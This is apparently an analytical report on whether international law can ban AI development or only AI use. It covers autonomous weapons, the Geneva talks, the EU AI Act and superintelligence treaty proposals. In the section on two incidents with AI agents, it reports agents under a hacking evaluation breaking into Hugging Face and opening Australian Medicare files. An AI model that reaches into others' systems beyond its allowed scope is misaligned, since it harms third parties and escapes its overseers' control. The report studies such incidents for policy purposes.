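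Inspecting AI development without exposing secrets will be difficult. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have already used physical signals like the ones they measured to recover the design and weights of AI models. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the problem reinforces itself, because a state that fears spying will restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access. His precedent is the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground tests after Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. He offers this as a warning and has no evidence yet that AI talks would go the same way, since no government has agreed to inspections of this kind.

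### A finished model gives little sign of itself

Training a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, produces a file of about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how intruders could copy such files out of a data centre through its main network, its management network or a hidden channel. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. One server with eight recent chips can run a trillion-parameter model on about ten kilowatts, a thousandth of the power a data centre must use before satellites can reliably detect it.

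A trained model is harder to find than a stock of nerve agent, which somebody has to store in drums or shells. Daley concludes that if inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning".

An inspector who found an AI system's file would still have trouble showing that the system was dangerous. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that experts on both sides could check such measurements against an objective standard, but finds no equivalent that would reveal an AI system's potential for harm in advance. Developers test for dangerous abilities, but experts disagree on what a pass or a failure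 proves.

A developer's internal use of a model is almost as hard to see. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. By then Microsoft's search engine had been running on it for several weeks, which Microsoft confirmed only on the day of the announcement. For those seven months, outsiders could learn what the model could do only from rumours or from people who had agreed to keep it confidential.

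Public release is the easiest stage to see, because the developer announces it. Anyone can find out who released the model and when, and other governments can try it. If the developer publishes the weights, others can copy them and no one can withdraw them. But release doesn't make the earlier stages visible. When DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, analysts disagreed about how many chips the company had, and its own reports were the main evidence. Release by itself also injures no state, so other governments have less reason to protest than they would after an attack.

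### Who chose the target?

The observability argument should be strongest for harmful use. States at war usually do learn that someone has attacked them, but they have more trouble telling whether AI was involved. A chemical weapon leaves traces in soil and blood that a laboratory can identify, but nothing in a bomb crater shows how the attacker chose the spot.

The first well-known case comes from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. The report said that in 2020 forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating convoys with drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a drone acting alone had killed anyone, or explain how it knew which mode the drones were in, but news reports soon announced the first killing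 by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that an operator had to press a button before the drone would attack. The weapon's presence in Libya was enough to establish a breach of the embargo, so the panel did not need to settle whether an operator had chosen the targets.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine shows what weapons can do more clearly than what they did. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its analysis of a Russian drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. Its experts found a commercial Nvidia computing module in recovered drones. The module shows that a drone could recognise objects without help, but unless its memory survives, it can't show whether the drone did so on a particular flight or whether a person had already marked the target. Many drones on both sides now let an operator choose a target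 and leave the last few hundred metres to software, in case jamming cuts the connection. To the people under attack, the final approach looks the same whether an operator or software chose the target.

The absence of AI can be easier to establish than its use. Many drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre to avoid jamming, and finding the fibre is good evidence that a person was steering.

Much of what is publicly known about the use of AI in attacks comes from the attackers. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on trucks and attacked several air bases. Its security service said afterwards that people had piloted the drones and that AI took over when the signal failed. Russia could count the damaged bombers but had no independent way to check that account. Insiders are another source. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* about Lavender,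 a system that they said had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli army disputed their description and said that analysts checked each target. Inspecting the ruins could not have settled how much the officers relied on the software.

The 2026 war against Iran raised the same problem. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign, a strike destroyed a girls' school in the town of Minab. Video evidence soon pointed to an American missile, so Iran knew whom to accuse. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped to select the school. In March the commander of US forces in the region said that his staff used AI tools to process large amounts of data and that people made the final decisions on what to hit. No one outside the American military could check that statement.

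A rule against autonomous targeting, which states have long discussed in Geneva, would forbid letting a machine make the decision to attack. In each of these wars the victims could protest against an attack on civilians or a breach of their territory, but they could not reliably protest that a machine had made the decision. This is a serious difficulty for the observability argument, because the ban on gas grew out of protests and denials about gas itself, and a government can't respond in the same way to a use of AI that it has not recognised.

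State hacking presents a similar difficulty, and the company that runs the AI sometimes knows more than the victim. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its model Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations.

### Images that the victim can see

AI-made intimate images are easier to recognise. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows she never posed for it, so she can tell it is fake without a laboratory or an inspector. Around the New Year of 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. Many of the results appeared publicly in replies to the victims' own posts, where the victims could see both the pictures and the accounts that had asked for them. Regulators in several countries began to act within days.

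Most people who make such images are less open. Someone can run a free image model on a home computer, which leaves no record with any company, and send the result from an anonymous account. Police may then be able to prove the harm but not find the person responsible. A victim may never learn about pictures shared only in a private chat.

The victim in these cases is a person, and the culprit is usually another private person, often in the same country, so one state rarely has cause to accuse another. As with torture, governments could still condemn the practice and make it a crime even though no state is a victim. But the harm is much less hidden than torture in a prison cell.

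### Two incidents with AI agents

In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered computer systems that belonged to others. Two of these incidents show how long it can take victims to learn what happened.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice of this on 10 September. Unless its own staff had already noticed the intrusion, the government did not know for twelve weeks that a foreign company's software had looked at its confidential records. A state cannot protest an intrusion it doesn't know about, so its silence is not evidence of what it thinks the law allows. The dates don't show whether the agent was still being tested or was working for a customer, which would determine whether the intrusion belongs to development or to use.

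The second incident came to light much faster. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, nine days after the attack began.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. By a strict definition, the harm therefore happened during development, before anyone had put the system to work outside the process that built it. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk also injured people while the weapon's owner was only making and storing it. But that leak was a failure of containment, whereas an agent with internet access can cause harm in another country by carrying on with its test. A ban on only the use of AI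 might miss such harm, and a ban on development would have a visible event to refer to.

Both incidents involved a company's agents, so neither is in itself an act of a state. A private company's conduct normally counts as a state's only in special circumstances, such as when the state directs or controls it. Australia or Hugging Face might have a complaint against OpenAI, but these events alone don't show that the United States did anything that another government could call a breach of a customary rule.

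### The stages compared

Harm from AI is generally easier to notice than a trained model in someone's possession. But it is easier to recognise a large training site as an AI facility than to recognise most attacks as the work of AI.

| Stage | Is there an event to see? | Can outsiders tell who is responsible? | Would an injured state learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at a very large site | Yes: construction, cooling and power supply, though not the computation | Usually the owner, often not the user | It could watch the site, but training alone has injured nobody |
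| Training at a small or hidden site | Rarely | Rarely | Probably only from chip records, spies or insiders |
| Holding a trained model | No | No, since copies are identical | Only after a leak or a reported theft |
| Use inside the developer | Usually not, unless harm spills out | Mostly through the company or its staff | Late, if at all |
| Public release | Yes, normally with an announcement | Yes | Yes, though release alone may injure nobody |
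| Military targeting by a state | The strike, but not the software's part in it | Often the attacker, seldom who or what chose the target | Of the strike at once; of AI's part through admissions, insiders or wreckage |
| Intimate images made by private persons | Yes, once the images circulate | Often not | Through victims' complaints |
| Intrusions by a company's agents | Sometimes, in the victim's own systems | For Hugging Face, the developer made the link | In the Medicare case, notice came after 84 days |

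## What does the argument predict for international bans on AI?

Applied to AI, the observability argument predicts that customary law will first ban uses that injure identifiable people and that other states can trace to a government. Such uses lead to accusations that the government has to answer. Bans on developing or holding AI systems should bind only the states that join a treaty. Uses that outsiders can't recognise as AI should go longest without a rule, even when the damage is obvious.

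Two developments would count strongly against the argument. One is a customary duty not to train some kind of model, accepted by states that had signed no treaty on it. The other is a customary rule on hidden uses of AI, such as using software to help choose targets, that formed before any rule on visible uses.

As of December 2026, no customary rule specific to AI was generally accepted, so the record can't yet confirm or refute these predictions. It does show which rules governments have been willing to discuss, which they have dropped, and sometimes why.

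### Companies build AI, but only states make custom

Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. This difference matters because, according to the United Nations commentary, the conduct of corporations, private individuals and armed groups is "neither creative nor expressive of customary international law" and is relevant only to the extent that states endorse or react to it.

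If every leading developer promised not to train models above a certain size and kept the promise for ten years, the companies' restraint would not count as state practice, because no state would have refrained from anything. Their restraint would start to matter if governments wrote the limit into law or protested when a foreign company exceeded it. A company that trained a forbidden model would not weaken a customary ban by doing so, but its government might if it defended the training as lawful.

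Government action toward companies does count as state practice. The commentary's examples of state conduct include laws, court decisions and "administrative guidance to the private sector", and conduct inside a state's own borders can be relevant. A regulator's order to switch off an image generator is therefore an act of the state. So is a law passed by California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, though a central government's practice usually carries more weight than a regional government's.

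Domestic restrictions on AI products rarely show *opinio juris*. A parliament can restrict a product to protect consumers without believing that international law requires it to do so, or that other states must do likewise. Governments that outlawed torture at home also denounced it abroad as unlawful, but few have yet done the same for any AI practice.

A state can also be responsible for what it lets others do from its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters badly damaged two British warships. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but concluded that it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A government that knew a company on its soil was sending AI agents into foreign networks, and did nothing, might face a similar claim. The accuser would have to show what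 the government knew, which is harder to see than the intrusion. Britain and the United States also doubt that states have such a duty in cyberspace.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Autonomous weapons are the only AI application on which states have come close to negotiating a specific international ban. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

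The Convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews, it gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations. Russia, Israel and the United States opposed binding rules, and the United States wanted a five-year process leading to non-binding guidelines.

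Most governments wanted more, and on 29 October 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The committee and the Assembly have voted on different texts since 2023, when 164 states asked only for a report on the subject, according to United Nations records. The 2025 figures come from *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and from the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

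| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support held steady as the texts became more demanding, but the opposition changed. In 2023 the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. In 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. China abstained. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes a French researcher who says China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", and who considers this ambiguity deliberate.

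The 163 votes are state practice, but they are poor evidence of an existing ban. Governments that call for negotiations on a rule treat it as not yet agreed, as 149 states did in Paris in 1989 when they called for a ban on possessing chemical weapons. Several leading developers of AI weapons also voted against or abstained. According to the United Nations commentary, "specially affected" does not mean powerful, and the practice should include that of states that had an opportunity to apply the rule. Autonomous drones are much cheaper than nuclear warheads, so the number of states with that opportunity should grow. A few military powers may then find it harder to block a rule than they did with nuclear weapons.

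#### Use, but not development

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons support the prediction that custom and general rules will concentrate on use. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements for a future instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version contains no references to design and development. The Swiss foreign ministry's announcement of the November outcome, reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), describes an instrument "aimed at regulating the use" of these weapons.

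According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), the Red Cross called for clear international rules on both the development and use of autonomous weapons, citing signs that AI systems could act beyond their makers' control. It would ban outright those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that are, in the words of an ICRC (2026) working paper, "designed or used" to target people directly. Because the second ban covers design as well as use, it would make a weapon unlawful before its first attack. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants to prohibit the development of weapons that target people, as Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports. These appeals cannot themselves create customary law, but governments' responses to them can count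 towards it.

The September text is weaker evidence for the observability argument than it first appears. The Convention's full title refers to restrictions "on the use of" certain weapons, and most of its protocols follow that pattern. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans using or transferring them but not making them. A forum set up to regulate use would probably produce a text about use regardless of what outsiders could see. The states that asked for the change also had a simpler motive. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. The rival explanation, that states protect weapons they expect to need, predicts the same result.

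#### Attacks whose autonomy nobody can prove

Governments can't agree on whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon against people. Before the conference, experts told the German news agency DPA that there was no evidence yet of such use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. But according to an AFP report in The Times of Israel, Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect in Ukraine. Public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

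The September changes would leave that problem in place. Human Rights Watch reports that the experts also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Of these, traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its decision, would most help an investigator find out whether a person chose the target. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the text also leaves out the use of AI to select targets for people to approve, and gives the Israeli army's systems in Gaza as an example. Bans on hidden uses are lagging, as the argument predicts, partly because governments have declined to make those uses easier to see.

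The experts' definition of the weapon could greatly affect how easily outsiders can prove a breach. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Wreckage might prove that a state has broken a rule based on what a weapon can do, but proving a breach of a rule based on whether a person took part in a particular attack would usually depend on the attacker's word. Outsiders may find it easier to prove that a state possesses an autonomous weapon than that it has used the autonomous mode, whereas the use of gas was easier to prove than its possession.

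Existing law also slows the growth of a specific rule on autonomous weapons. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, including attacks with these weapons, so victims can protest without mentioning software. Such protests reinforce the old rule but don't help create a new one. After 1925, by contrast, victims of gas could cite a text about gas. The Geneva experts could write a similar text on autonomous weapons. It could help even if it is not binding, because the United Nations commentary allows custom to be identified by starting with a written text and then looking for practice that matches it.

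Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the consensus forum. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) pointed out that states had made the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions through independent processes. A treaty made this way could ban development as well as use, but it would bind only its members, and five countries near Russia have left the landmine treaty since December 2025.

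### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. The original list includes scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons, and indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

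Article 5 of the EU AI Act mostly forbids placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but not building one.

| What someone does with a banned system | Does Article 5 apply? |
|---|---|
| Researches or builds it before release | No |
| Tests it in real-world conditions | It can, since the research exemption doesn't cover such tests |
| Sells it or first supplies it in the EU | Yes, except for live facial recognition by police |
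| Uses it, including in-house | Yes, with exceptions for police |
| Uses it only for military or national security purposes | No, because the Act doesn't cover them |

A company may therefore build software that reads employees' emotions, but may not sell it to employers in the EU. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places covers only use, so a manufacturer may sell the cameras and software.

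The EU AI Act's line between development and use matches the observability argument's prediction, but visibility probably isn't the reason for it. European regulators can demand documents and inspect companies, which foreign governments can't do to one another, and the Act regulates development in other ways. The reason given in its preamble is that the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Lawmakers drew the line even where regulators could inspect development, which is some evidence that it has causes that would remain if all development were visible.

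The Act alone is unlikely to create customary law. It records the practice of 27 states, but Article 5 does not state that international law already forbids social scoring everywhere. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights also mentions bans only in relation to use. Its general duties apply throughout an AI system's life, including its design, but its parties must consider whether to ban or suspend only "certain uses".

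### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not limit the development of AI for early warning, intelligence or military planning, all of which could influence that decision.

The two leaders made a political commitment rather than a treaty, and they set up no way to verify it. Biden left office two months later. TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* reports a later vote on a broader text from Mexico and others, which called for human oversight and control in the systems that govern nuclear weapons. The text passed by 115 votes to 8. The United States and other nuclear-armed states voted against it, and Japan abstained, citing the balance between AI's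 opportunities and its risks.

The American vote shows resistance to a general UN rule. It doesn't show that Washington wants machines to launch missiles, since US nuclear policy in 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end nuclear use. The vote fits a wider change in which the United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, saying that it risked leading towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A promise that a state treats only as its own policy doesn't supply *opinio juris*.

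Human control of a launch is also nearly impossible to observe. If a state fired a missile, its victims could not tell whether the president had acted on a false alarm from software. If nobody fires, observers cannot tell whether humans have kept careful control or a system has simply not made a mistake yet. Deliberate abstention is therefore hard to prove, as it is for a state whose bunkers hold no nerve agent.

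Even so, a rule on nuclear control has one advantage over a rule on cyber intrusions, because no nuclear power openly claims a right to let a machine decide on its own to start a nuclear war. A customary ban on torture formed partly because no government defended torture, although the conduct was hidden. The nuclear powers have so far avoided saying that the law requires human control, but if they said so, their declarations could matter even though nobody could inspect their command centres.

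### Proposals to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing it and broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it. The statement contained no verification terms, and signatures from private individuals aren't state practice.

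The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a detailed draft agreement the following month. It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid anyone to train a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to operate in declared and monitored facilities. The agreement would also stop research that could bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

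The limit of 16 chips looks extreme until one works out what a small hidden site could do. At the training speed assumed earlier, a third of the chip's peak, 16 H100s perform about 1.06 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. They would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.06 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds

to reach the ceiling, which is about three years. A cheat could stay below the registration limit only by waiting that long or by linking many small sites. A limit of 1,000 chips would cut the wait to 18 days. The price of the stricter limit is that inspectors would have to watch thousands of ordinary users, including universities and hospitals.

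Other proposals set higher ceilings, up to 10²⁷ calculations. These are easier to police, because exceeding them takes a larger site, but they would also allow much more capable models. The draft's publishers said that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and no state has since accepted one.

All these proposals depend on treaties, as the observability argument predicts for bans on development, so they would not bind states that refuse to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the same institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the treaty's members should be ready to destroy a data centre in a country that trained a forbidden model. International law would probably not allow this, because a state outside the treaty would not be breaking it and, on the usual view, training a model is not an armed attack that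 would justify force in self-defence. The Security Council could authorise action or order a state to stop, as it ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991, but two of the countries with the leading developers can veto its decisions.

Some strategists expect states to act without legal authority. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of dominant AI. The threat might deter a government, but secret sabotage would contribute little to customary law, because if neither side admitted it, other states would have no claim to accept or reject.

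### If the first harm cannot be undone

Advocates of these bans can object that custom would come too late. The customary ban on gas grew out of attacks that other governments could see and condemn, and those governments survived to make the rule. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system killed or permanently disempowered most people, nobody would be in a position to protest.

Suppose a customary rule needs *n* visible violations before it forms, and each violation has a chance *p* of doing irreversible harm. If the chances are independent, the chance of reaching the rule without such harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. SIPRI counted four wars with significant chemical attacks between 1925 and 1973. If *n* is four, the chance is 96% when *p* is 1%, 66% when *p* is 10%, and 6% when *p* is 50%. Nobody knows the right value of *p* for advanced AI, and four is only an illustration, but the calculation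 shows why people who think *p* is large don't want to rely on custom.

A customary ban can form before a weapon has had any victims, though. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, and the Red Cross study, published ten years later, lists the ban on their use as customary. The United Nations commentary sets no minimum period, so a rule can form quickly if practice is general enough. However, the states that were developing the lasers accepted the ban, while the leading military powers have not accepted one on autonomous weapons. The customary rule on lasers also concerned use, and a similar rule for superintelligence might come too late, because it would apply only after someone had built and used the system.

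A verified treaty can come before any harm, and inspectors can look for violations instead of waiting for victims. This is the most complete answer to the objection, but it takes time and requires states' consent. The tools for checking AI work are still at an early stage, and an agreement without them could fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did when the Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its programme. Fujimoto and Benz also note that negotiations move slowly while AI changes quickly. They suggest that it may be too early for limits, and that states could begin by sharing information about their military AI.

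Governments could ban a step in AI development that outsiders can see, such as very large training runs, as they restricted nuclear explosions without being able to inspect every weapons laboratory. The EU already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. This rule does not ban such runs, and it relies on the developer's own records.

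Satellites can find the largest computing sites but can't show what a site is computing, so a training limit needs more help from inspectors than a test ban does. Better methods may also let developers train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a fixed limit would protect less over time. Visibility also wouldn't guarantee a customary rule, since states have accepted none against nuclear or anti-satellite tests.

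Duties to report incidents would help most if serious but recoverable failures came before irrecoverable ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. By comparison, the Australian government waited 84 days for notice that an OpenAI agent had opened Medicare files. But California's definition of a critical incident is narrow and might not have covered that intrusion. The law also doesn't require anyone to tell a foreign government.

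The international convention on nuclear accidents offers a model. States adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it requires a party to notify other countries if a release of radioactive material from its territory could affect them. A similar duty for AI would let states know that they had been harmed, so that they could protest. It would not help if the first incident was irreversible, and a government might be tempted to interpret the duty narrowly when its own leading company was at fault.

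### The case for regulating only use

Many people in the AI industry and academia think governments should leave AI development alone. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning project, argued for this in 2024 while opposing a California bill on large models. He compared general-purpose AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that a government can judge whether a bomb is dangerous but can't sensibly make motor manufacturers guarantee that nobody will build one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether they were used in risky settings.

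Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more generally in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that powerful AI will affect the world through many separate decisions to deploy it, which gives institutions time to respond. They think preventing the spread of AI would require intrusive control over widely available knowledge and concentrate power in a few companies or governments. They prefer to make society resilient through better cybersecurity and more capable regulators.

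In talks on autonomous weapons, China has been the most prominent supporter of a ban limited to use. The 2021 Human Rights Watch list of 40 countries that wanted new law on these weapons marks China as "on use only". Such a ban would let China continue to develop them. China later defined the weapons it considers unacceptable so narrowly that few armies would want to build one. One of its criteria is that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

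The observability argument implies that only a ban on use has much chance of binding states that refuse to join a treaty. Advocates of regulating use seldom make this point in its favour. If the countries most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to sign a treaty, a weaker rule that binds them may do more good than a stronger one that doesn't. This advantage applies only to uses that other states can recognise, so it is much smaller for autonomous targeting than for openly repressive uses.

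The two sides disagree mainly about when the danger begins. If AI can do great harm only after someone chooses to deploy it, then rules on deployment come early enough, and limits on training add burdens for little benefit. If a system can escape its developer's control or act against others while still being tested, a ban on use may apply too late. The attack on Hugging Face by agents still under evaluation shows that harm can happen during testing. That damage was recoverable, so the incident doesn't show whether irreversible harm is likely.

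A rule could move the boundary between development and use by treating a system as "in use" from the first time its developer runs it with access to the outside world. That would cover an evaluation in which agents reach the internet, and other states could detect at least some of the effects. It would not cover a model that someone copies out of the laboratory before that first run.
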